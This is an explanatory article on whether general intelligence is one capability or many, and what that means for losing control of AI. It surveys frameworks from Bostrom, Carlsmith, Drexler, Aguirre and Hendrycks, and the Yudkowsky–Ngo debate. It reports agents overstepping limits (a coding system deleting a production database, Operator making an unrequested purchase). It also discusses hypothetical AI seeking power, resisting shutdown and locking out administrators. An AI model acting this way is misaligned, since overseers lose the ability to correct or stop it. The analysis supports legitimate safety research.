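# General intelligence as separable capabilities, and the risk of combining them

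## Two ways of thinking about general intelligence and its danger

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the ability to perform well across a wide variety of tasks, including tasks that nobody specifically prepared the system for. A chess program lacks this ability, but humans have a good deal of it, and several companies are trying to build machines with at least as much. Mathematicians and philosophers have warned for decades that such machines could escape human control. Much of the argument about that warning depends on what kind of thing general intelligence is. Some writers treat it as a single quantity, and others as a collection of abilities that developers can build, withhold and connect separately.

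Suppose a company owns an AI system that is good at planning projects lasting several weeks, writing software and persuading people. If the system came to pursue an aim its owners did not intend, it could work out that it needed access to a certain computer, talk an employee into giving it the password, and write a program to use that access. Now suppose the company instead owns three systems, each with one of these abilities. The planner produces schedules but cannot carry them out, the code-writer writes whatever program somebody requests, and the persuader drafts letters. The company has the same abilities in both cases, and the dispute is about whether it also faces the same danger.

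### A level or a combination

On the single-quantity view, general intelligence is one underlying thing that a system can have more or less of. An early source for this view is the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

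That argument depends on only one of the activities in Good's definition, the design of machines. A machine that surpassed every engineer at designing machines, but was mediocre at poetry and diplomacy, could start the process just as well. The process would lead to a machine that outdoes people at everything only if gains in one activity carry over to the rest, as the single-quantity view implies.

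The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the view its best-known form. In a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity owes its dominant position on Earth to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. In a later book of the same name, he defined a superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest", and argued that people would find such a system difficult to control. The chess program Fritz plays far better than people but doesn't meet this definition, because it is good at nothing else (Wikipedia).

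Read literally, this definition is a condition on a long list of domains. Yudkowsky's 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent* makes the list explicit by grading machine performance separately in each domain, from worse than most humans up to optimal. It reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either far better than all humans or optimal. The second option covers domains such as noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player cannot beat a competent person. Such a definition does not require the grades to rise together.

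The account of why a superintelligence would be dangerous treats intelligence as a single quantity. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) drew intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, and argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. By intelligence he meant roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He then argued that agents with a "sufficient level" of it would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims whatever their final goals. These aims include staying in existence, because an agent that still exists later can do more towards its goal, and keeping that goal unchanged. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the reasons for pursuing these aims and to act on them effectively. Bostrom acknowledged in a parenthesis that even a superintelligent agent might lack full skill of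 this kind in some domains.

This view predicts that control fails above a certain level of intelligence. That is little comfort for the company with three separate systems, because a planner good enough to manage weeks of varied work would already be most of the way to writing code and persuading people, which rely on the same underlying ability. Bostrom's scheme also allows for danger from several systems at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, explains that one of the forms he described is a "collective" superintelligence made of smaller intellects, which improves when somebody adds members or organises them better.

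On the component view, general intelligence is a collection of component capabilities, meaning abilities that researchers can describe and measure one at a time. Developers can build some and leave out others, and they or someone else can combine them later. The forecast is that control fails once a single working system has certain capabilities, each in sufficient amount. On this view, the company with three systems is safer than the company with one, at least until someone connects the three into what some researchers call patchwork AGI, general capability that arises from many narrower agents working together.

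The disagreement matters when developers can raise some capabilities without raising others. Suppose a system has scores for planning, coding and persuasion, that some combinations of high scores are dangerous, and that a higher score never makes a system easier to control. If a single quantity, *g*, drives all three scores, so that each rises whenever *g* does, the system becomes dangerous at one value of *g* and stays dangerous above it. The systems above that value are then the same ones that have dangerous combinations of scores, so both views lead to the same forecast. If developers can set the scores independently, they can raise planning and coding while holding persuasion down. The system may then never reach a dangerous combination, provided that very good planning and coding are not dangerous by themselves.

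### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Discussing both views requires two terms, capability and propensity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with more than 100 contributing experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the term for what a system can do in ideal conditions, when people draw the ability out skilfully and give the system enough resources. A propensity is how readily a system does something it is able to do. The persuader in the example may be quite capable of writing a threatening letter but almost never write one.

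An affordance is a means a system has of acting on the world, such as internet access or a bank account. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. For instance, a system may have the technical access to read a social media site but lack permission to post there. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. It might create files, fill in forms on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents.

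Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Official definitions differ on how hard it must be to reverse. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On a broad reading, as Stix and colleagues point out, a model that cheats on a test qualifies, because its user cannot reliably direct it to do the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much stricter and requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

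Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer oversee them properly. Most of the argument between the two views concerns the active kind, in which a system behaves in ways that defeat oversight. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) consider only active cases, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

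The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: a system must have capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, also separates capabilities from propensities and lists both. The capabilities include deception, autonomous replication (a system making and running copies of itself) and situational awareness, which includes a system recognising when it is being tested. The propensities include power-seeking and reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut without doing the intended task). The European code mixes the two in its list of possible sources, which puts self-replication, a capability, next to power-seeking, a propensity.

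These lists loosely support the component view, since their compilers evidently think it useful to consider the items one by one. But someone who holds the single-quantity view can accept every item as a symptom of high general intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts do not agree on what "combination or level" of capabilities loss of control would require, and that phrase fits both views.

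### Three degrees of loss of control

"Hard to control" can describe anything from a nuisance to human extinction, so it needs a scale. To build one, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They charted those 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm), and then distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

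Deviation is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily and cheaply. Examples from Stix and colleagues include a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage. A 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation.

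Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category. In one, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The other four scenarios involve strict loss of control, which is permanent and affects all of humanity, with extinction as the main case. Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees. The least costly scenario they found would cost about $30 billion, some twenty times the upper limit of deviation.

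The chart has two axes, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the chart has no place for an event that did enormous damage and then stopped at once. In practice, the three degrees are a single scale of cost divided by two thresholds, which is still much better than no scale.

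The degree of capability matters to the dispute because Good and Bostrom were concerned with systems at the highest levels. A system might need outstanding ability at nearly everything to cause strict loss of control, but much less to shut down a port for a month if it had the wrong affordances. A claim that some combination of capabilities is dangerous is therefore incomplete without the degree of capability involved.

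### Three questions that need separate answers

Writers on this subject often conflate three questions: whether intelligence is one thing, whether real systems can have some capabilities without others, and what happens when someone combines separate capabilities. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Even if intelligence is one thing, a system could have some capabilities without others. If one of two equally gifted students trains as a surgeon and the other as a barrister, ten years later they cannot do each other's jobs. This is close to the engineer K. Eric Drexler's distinction between the capacity to learn and the competence that learning produces. Similarly, a developer who trains two copies of one model on different material may end up with two quite different sets of capabilities.

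Even if intelligence is many separate capabilities, it might be impractical to get them one at a time. The camera, microphone and satellite receiver in a smartphone have no common core, yet it is hard to buy a smartphone without all of them because manufacturers find it easier to include everything. Similarly, if developers train every model on the same broad collection of text, their models may acquire planning, coding and persuasion together simply because of that training data.

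Evidence that capabilities are separable would not tell anyone what to expect from combining them. Connecting Fritz to the persuader would only produce a chess program that can also write persuasively. If the planner, the code-writer and the persuader each passed its output to the next, they might come close to the single system in the opening example, or they might lose track of the task after a few exchanges. And if the combined system did prove hard to control, that would not show that its abilities were never separate, since separate things can be dangerous together, as petrol and a lit match are.

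There is least evidence about what happens when capabilities are combined. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 for evidence of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. They rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative". These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The review did not model how the eight properties would act together. Similarly, according to Stix and colleagues, AI companies usually set safety thresholds for one capability at a time and make no provision for a model with moderate levels of two capabilities at once.

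## How general intelligence has been divided into parts

Anyone who holds the component view has to say what the components are. Some researchers start from the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. Others separate the ability to learn from the ability to perform tasks, or list a few broad properties of a whole system. Each division implies a different point at which a system becomes dangerous.

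### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its detailed list of these abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human intelligence that draws on more than a century of factor analysis. This statistical technique finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly.

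*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, the middle layer has 16 broad ones, and the top layer is a general factor, a single number per person that accounts statistically for much of the variation across many different tests. Hendrycks and colleagues took the middle layer, dropped six physical or sensory abilities and made ten from the rest. These groupings come from differences among people, so machine abilities need not fall into the same groups.

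Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points out of 100. The tests resemble those that psychologists give people. For example, the system must plan a 14-day trip through three cities that meets several conditions, or recall something from the day before to test its memory. People grade the system by hand with the best tests available, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different scores. They scored two OpenAI models as follows.

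| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in attention) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (retaining new information) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling it fluently and accurately) | 4 | 4 |
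| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only these two models, both now old. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected the later model GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside a scaffold (software that gives a model tools, memory and a working procedure). He doubted it would reach 100% on every ability, but gave no figure.

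The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, so a strong ability can make up for a weak or missing one. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, the same as a system with nine points out of ten on everything, even though the first system would need to be given the same information again each day. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points towards general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

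A geometric mean would show the gap. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. If the forgetful system scored 1% on memory storage instead, its geometric mean would be about 63%, while the even system would stay at 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. That comparison fits multiplying the scores better than adding them, as they chose to do.

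The weights are also a poor guide to danger. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat, though it is central to Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would resist control. Hendrycks and colleagues define several worrying kinds of system separately, by what each can do, and do not name a score at which AI becomes dangerous. A "Self-Sustaining AI", for example, can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and a "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens. Either could arrive before or after AGI.

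Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of people, then seeing where each system's results fall in the human distribution. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to build the tests, which did not yet exist.

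Both lists have ten entries, but they overlap only in part. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mathematics as a separate ability and spread social skill across knowledge, vision and reasoning, whereas Burnell and colleagues list social skill separately but not mathematics. Both teams started from research on human minds, so even a list based on that research depends a good deal on the judgement of whoever draws it up.

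### Learning and doing

In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler splits intelligence into just two parts, the ability to learn and the ability to do things. He writes that people call a child intelligent for what she can learn and an adult intelligent for what she can do. A child may have few skills but pick up new ones quickly, while an expert with anterograde amnesia, a condition that stops new memories from forming, may be highly skilled but learn nothing.

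The word "intelligence" covers both learning and doing because the two always go together in healthy people. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse the two as a result. AI developers typically keep them apart by training a model, testing it, and releasing copies that do not keep training themselves. An examiner can measure doing by setting a task and marking the result, but measuring learning means picking a task the system cannot yet do, letting it practise, and recording how quickly it improves.

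Drexler argues that the familiar stories of AI escaping control depend on a single system that modifies itself while acting in the world. If a system instead learns in a separate process, developers can choose what it learns from and test the result before anyone uses it. He does not think this removes every danger, and he warns in his 2019 report that the same capabilities could empower malicious people.

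GPT-5's scores closely resemble those of the amnesiac expert, with ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this memory gap "amnesia" and regard it as a defect that developers must repair to reach AGI. On Drexler's account, the same gap helps make AI systems manageable, so repairing it would remove a safeguard.

The zero also overstates the gap. An agent that reads the notes it made yesterday has in effect learned something, even though the model has not changed. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They consider long inputs an inefficient substitute for memory, and one that fails on tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated context.

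### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) reads the letters AGI as three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it able to do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading programs have strong autonomy, but GPT-4 does not.

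A system with strong generality has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't deliberately trained to do, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has strong generality, but AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, does not. A system with strong intelligence matches human experts on the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold meets this standard, but GPT-4 does not.

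Aguirre considers the risk most acute when a system is high in all three properties, a combination that he said in 2025 only humans had. He considers a system more manageable if it lacks any one of them. For instance, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a highly capable general system might only be able to answer questions.

These definitions are less separate than they look. The standard for intelligence is higher for a general system, so graders must assess a system's generality before its intelligence. For a narrow system, the standard is so low that a program doing one trivial job as well as an expert would pass. Generality also includes the ability to learn that Drexler describes. Aguirre's examples of strong generality include MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go, shogi and Atari games. MuZero's learning method is general because it works for all of those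 games, but a copy trained on chess can play only chess.

Under the three properties, Aguirre lists 15 more specific capabilities that were still below human expert level in general-purpose AI. For example, he associates planning and self-direction with autonomy, and memory and world-modelling with intelligence. He adds that an increase in one capability typically goes along with increases in others. If so, a developer who improves a system's memory to make it more intelligent may also make it more autonomous.

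### Advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) focuses on AI systems with three properties. He chose these properties to analyze one particular disaster, in which AI systems seek power over people and permanently get it.

- **Advanced capability** means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The system must be able to automate those tasks more or less fully, but it need not be good at everything.
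- **Agentic planning** means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify. Nor does the planner in the opening example, which produces schedules but pursues nothing with them.
- **Strategic awareness** means that the model behind the plans covers power itself. The system can work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

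Carlsmith's argument depends on all three. Like Bostrom, he thinks that some intermediate aims, above all gaining power, help with almost any final goal. This gives a system a reason to seek power only if it plans, choosing actions for their results. It also needs strategic awareness to recognise that power would help. A system with both might try to gain power, but without advanced capability it would be bad at everything that brings power, and people could easily stop it.

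One of Carlsmith's examples is a system that runs an electricity grid. Its objectives are flawed, so in certain storms it supplies one town and cuts off another. This could do serious harm, but the system does not try to gain more computing power or resist the engineers who come to fix it, so Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous than one that does. The properties also have to work together. He gives the example of a brilliant hacker who writes badly, who is less of a threat when seeking power through journalism.

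In his view, a system with the three properties is dangerous only if its objectives are also faulty. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and sets his own low enough to include some systems that may pose little threat. He offers no test for planning, and counts a system as a planner if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as one.

Carlsmith describes an experiment which suggests that systems may sometimes seek resources without much planning. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them. It is unclear how much the agents planned this. But trial and error works well in a game that a program can replay millions of times. Carlsmith argues that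 planning is most useful in complex, unfamiliar situations that offer few chances to practise, and a real attempt to gain power over people would be such a situation.

### Four systems in each division

The divisions are easier to compare when each is applied to the same four systems. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The auction bidder is an imaginary but ordinary program that buys advertising space on websites, placing thousands of bids a minute without human approval and updating its price estimates after each sale. The small chatbot is a language model that fits on a phone and only answers questions. The frontier agent is one of the strongest models of late 2026, running inside a scaffold.

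| System | Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Learning and doing (Drexler) | Autonomy, generality, intelligence (Aguirre) | Capability, planning, awareness (Carlsmith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Close to 0% | Expert at one game; no learning after training | Intelligence only | Planning only |
| Auction bidder | Close to 0% | Skilled at one job; learns while working | Autonomy and intelligence | None |
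| Small chatbot | Points mainly for knowledge, language and mathematics | Modest skills; no lasting learning after training | Generality only | Planning unclear; other two lacking |
| Frontier agent | Probably above 57% | Expert at many jobs; learns through notes | All three | Planning and awareness; advanced capability in some tasks |

Several of these placements are debatable. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner without strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. He leaves open whether GPT-3, an early language model, plans its output, and the same question applies to the small chatbot. The chatbot may write sensibly about what would happen if someone switched it off, but that counts as strategic awareness only if it uses the knowledge to make plans. Whether the frontier agent has advanced capability depends on the task and on how strictly one reads the requirement to automate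 it fully.

The auction bidder has two of Aguirre's three properties, and it learns while it acts, as Drexler's self-modifying systems do. Yet nobody expects it to take over anything. Under Aguirre's scheme, this is because it is narrow. Under Carlsmith's, it is because the bidder has no model of the world beyond prices and clicks.

### Whether generality and agency are parts

Aguirre treats generality as one of the parts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as the result of having all ten parts, so it cannot be one of them. Todd similarly defines generality as how many tasks a system can do, and capability as how well it does each one. Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, which a collection of AI tools could have even if no single tool did. Carlsmith leaves generality out and requires ability only at "some set of tasks", though a system with strategic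 awareness would need a fairly broad model of the world.

If generality is a separate part of intelligence, developers might be able to leave it out and still build a system that is expert in medicine. If it is only a count of a system's other abilities, developers can limit it only by limiting those abilities, and every new skill or tool makes the system slightly more general. In that case, the company that connected its planner, code-writer and persuader would have made a more general system without training anything.

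Agency is even less clearly a capability. The ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition include planning but not acting independently on a plan. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency, and criticises it for not stating whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. Autonomy, as Aguirre uses the term, depends partly on what a system can do and partly on how closely people supervise it. Agentic planning, in Carlsmith's sense, requires a system to have objectives, which are not skills.

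Agency seems to mix things that the previous section kept apart. Drawing up a workable plan is a capability, and starting on it without waiting for an instruction is a propensity. Access to a company's accounts is an affordance, and authorisation to use them overnight is a permission. The owners of a frontier agent could make it ask before every step one day and let it run unattended the next, without changing its abilities or its score on any test of them.

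Agency can also come from the way people arrange several systems. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with separate programs. One generates plans, a second predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for other systems. No single program need aim to raise the company's earnings, but together they plan and act to do so, and someone who examined each one separately might find no agentic planner.

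## The argument that the parts share one core

People can describe and test abilities separately even when nobody can build them separately. Driving red cars and driving blue cars could be listed and tested as two abilities, but a system trained only on red cars would learn to drive blue ones too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this comparison in a 2021 online debate with Ngo about how hard it would be to control advanced AI. He thought people who propose an AI that does one thing but not another often fail to see how much the two have in common.

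Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that ignorance can also mislead people in the opposite direction, because people will tend to lump human abilities together as long as nobody knows how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of the brain's separate regions for vision and hearing would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. The dispute is over whether planning, coding and persuasion mostly share one underlying mechanism, as red and blue cars do, or depend on separate ones, as sight and hearing do.

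### The human example

Humans evolved to find food, raise children and deal with one another in small groups. They later learned to farm, do physics and reach the Moon, though natural selection never favored skill at building rockets. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that people design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. If such a modest change made farming, physics and spaceflight possible, these abilities probably rely on the same machinery, and a developer who reproduced it in software would get all of them.

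The timing counts against this argument. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and modern physics a few centuries old. Brains changed little while nearly all of these achievements came about, so something else must explain them, most obviously accumulated culture. Each generation learned what earlier ones had discovered and added a little. The Moon landing took hundreds of thousands of workers, none of whom could have managed it alone. It looks more like the work of a patchwork AGI made of people than of one general mind.

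In Drexler's terms, culture supplies much of what people can do, but they need an ability to learn before they can absorb it. A chimpanzee raised in a human family does not learn physics, whereas most human children can learn either to farm or to solve equations, depending on who teaches them.

Ngo suggested that this ability might be unusually broad in humans because genes carry too little information to pass on what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world afresh. Developers can copy a trained network with everything it has learned, so an AI system might become highly skilled without needing a child's flexibility. Yudkowsky accepted that the genetic bottleneck helps explain why humans generalise so well.

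The brain also has many specialised parts. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on whether intelligence is one method or many, describes adults who can no longer tell faces apart after damage to one region, but can still tell objects apart. A much rarer condition has the reverse effect. Specialisation also increases with experience. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But in people born blind, the region that normally handles vision can take over reading braille. The adult brain may be a collection of specialised parts, but a more general way of learning could have produced many of them.

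### Planning as a common core

Yudkowsky's own case for a shared core is mainly about planning. A system that plans considers possible actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and picks an action with a high score. A mathematician does this when looking for an intermediate result that might lead to a theorem, and a cat does a simpler version when it moves its limbs to catch a mouse. On this account, planning works the same way in every field, so a system that could plan how to develop a new drug could also plan how to take control of the laboratory.

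Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect training to produce such a planner. A hard problem contains many different subproblems. Training could in principle find a separate trick for each, but he expected it to first find a set of methods that works for all of them. Those methods would then work on problems the system had not been trained to solve.

Ngo asked whether this ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He thought a system trained only to prove theorems could far surpass people without having any goals about the outside world. He argued that human brains evolved to do things much like taking over a tribe, and hardly at all to do science, so it should be easier to build an AI that is as good as Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. He also expected systems to lack abilities that their training gave them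 no reason to develop. For example, a system that learned to run experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of its task after a week, because nobody had trained its long-term memory.

Yudkowsky's replies were less absolute than the example of the red and blue cars suggests. He said his model of intelligence allowed for a superhuman theorem-prover that was not an agent, and that he would pursue one at once if a proof alone could save the world. He thought analysing data that other people had collected was more dangerous than pure mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than active science. A scientist who designs experiments has to model the real world, think up rival hypotheses and find a set-up whose result would tell them apart, which already involves planning about the effects of one's own actions.

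Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a system can have a little of this ability. Ngo thought that it could, and that the amount might depend on the training data. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the underlying equipment. He said that in the sixteenth century, asking for one mRNA vaccine would not have been very different from asking for a hundred million.

Ngo then proposed a planner that only writes plans for situations someone describes to it. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be noticeably less dangerous, but objected that anyone could describe the real world to it, and the same system, with no internal change, would then produce plans that work in the real world. By his argument, the schedule-writing planner in the opening example is also one small step from being dangerous. A person still has to take that step, by carrying out the plans or by giving the system the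 means to do so, and on the component view this is the step to control.

The debate took place when the best-known language model was GPT-3, which could reason a little but barely act. Ngo found it encouraging that such models had learned to reason without first learning to act in complicated environments, and said he would otherwise have been significantly less optimistic. Developers now train their models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, often on tasks with many steps. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no catastrophe followed. But the leading models also write software and work as agents, so their success does not show that anyone can build a system that can only do mathematics.

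In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth, according to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) similarly describes the companies' aim as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". This warning doesn't apply to a narrow system that stays narrow, but in 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that a useful one would. He expected the successors of existing methods to generalise to taking over the world once they became sufficiently superhuman at almost any task. He thought this might happen relatively late with theorem-proving, but considered every profitable task more dangerous.

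Yudkowsky said that he had repeatedly failed to explain what all these tasks have in common. Others therefore have to judge his account by its predictions. The clearest prediction is that skill in one field brings skill in others. Researchers can check this by measuring whether models' scores on different tests rise together.

### Generality as a yes-or-no property

Some alignment researchers go further and hold that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. They compare it to Turing-completeness. A machine is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A simple pocket calculator is not, however fast it is. By analogy, a mind is general if it can form new concepts to fit whatever it encounters and then build further concepts out of those, as people do when they think of a mass of traders as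 a market.

If the parts share one core, nobody can build a general intelligence that works only in mathematics. Inventing a new branch of mathematics requires the ability to handle unfamiliar concepts, and a system with that ability could also invent deception. Deleting a dangerous skill would achieve little, because the system could work it out again. Experiments that remove skills from existing models would not settle whether the argument is right unless those models already count as general.

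Turing-completeness is an awkward comparison, though, because even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If general intelligence requires similarly little, AI systems may have achieved it years ago without any sudden change in what they could do.

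A Turing-complete system can also be very slow. Rule 110 could in principle run a chess program, but too slowly to be useful in a game. Whether people can keep control of an AI system depends partly on how quickly and reliably it works things out, and both are matters of degree.

Supporters of the yes-or-no view answer that a general core could form inside a system before it much affects what the system does, just as humans had modern brains long before they had cities. But a weak system with such a core would then be hard to tell from a strong system without one. This defends the claim by making it very difficult to test from the outside until systems are already dangerous.

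### What a competent agent must know

One part of the case for a common core has a mathematical proof. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its world.

The proof concerns an idealised world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the world moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes over time. The agent always sees which state it is in and never chooses at random. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of the next-state probabilities for every state and action.

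Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A cleaning robot, for example, might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, on every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have, where *δ* is zero for a perfect agent.

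The theorem states that an outsider who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate of every *P*, with an error no larger than

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The estimate is then within about 0.075 of the truth at a depth of 101, and within about 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. At the greater depth, an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate would still give an estimate within about 0.022. The bound is weaker for rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can still be many times the true probability.

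The proof works by having the agent choose between bets. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 30% of pushes. The outsider gives it the goal of pressing one of two buttons and then pushing the door 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 5, more than five openings are almost certain, so a competent robot presses the right button. When *r* is 60, it presses the left. The outsider raises *r* one step at a time and notes where the robot switches, which will be close to 30. Dividing that value by 100 gives an estimate of the probability. An imperfect robot may switch somewhat early or late, but a longer series of pushes narrows the error. The outsider can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

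Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell with depth at about the predicted rate.

The result does not apply to an agent that only ever has to achieve something in the next step. Such an agent need not contain a world model, because it can choose the action most likely to work without estimating how likely that is.

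This supports Yudkowsky's account up to a point. If a world includes a switch that turns the agent off, an agent competent at enough goals in that world must have information about what the switch does. That information is a large part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. But the theorem does not show that the agent has goals of its own, because the goals are inputs and the same agent would pursue whichever one somebody supplied. Richens and colleagues also note that they proved only that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

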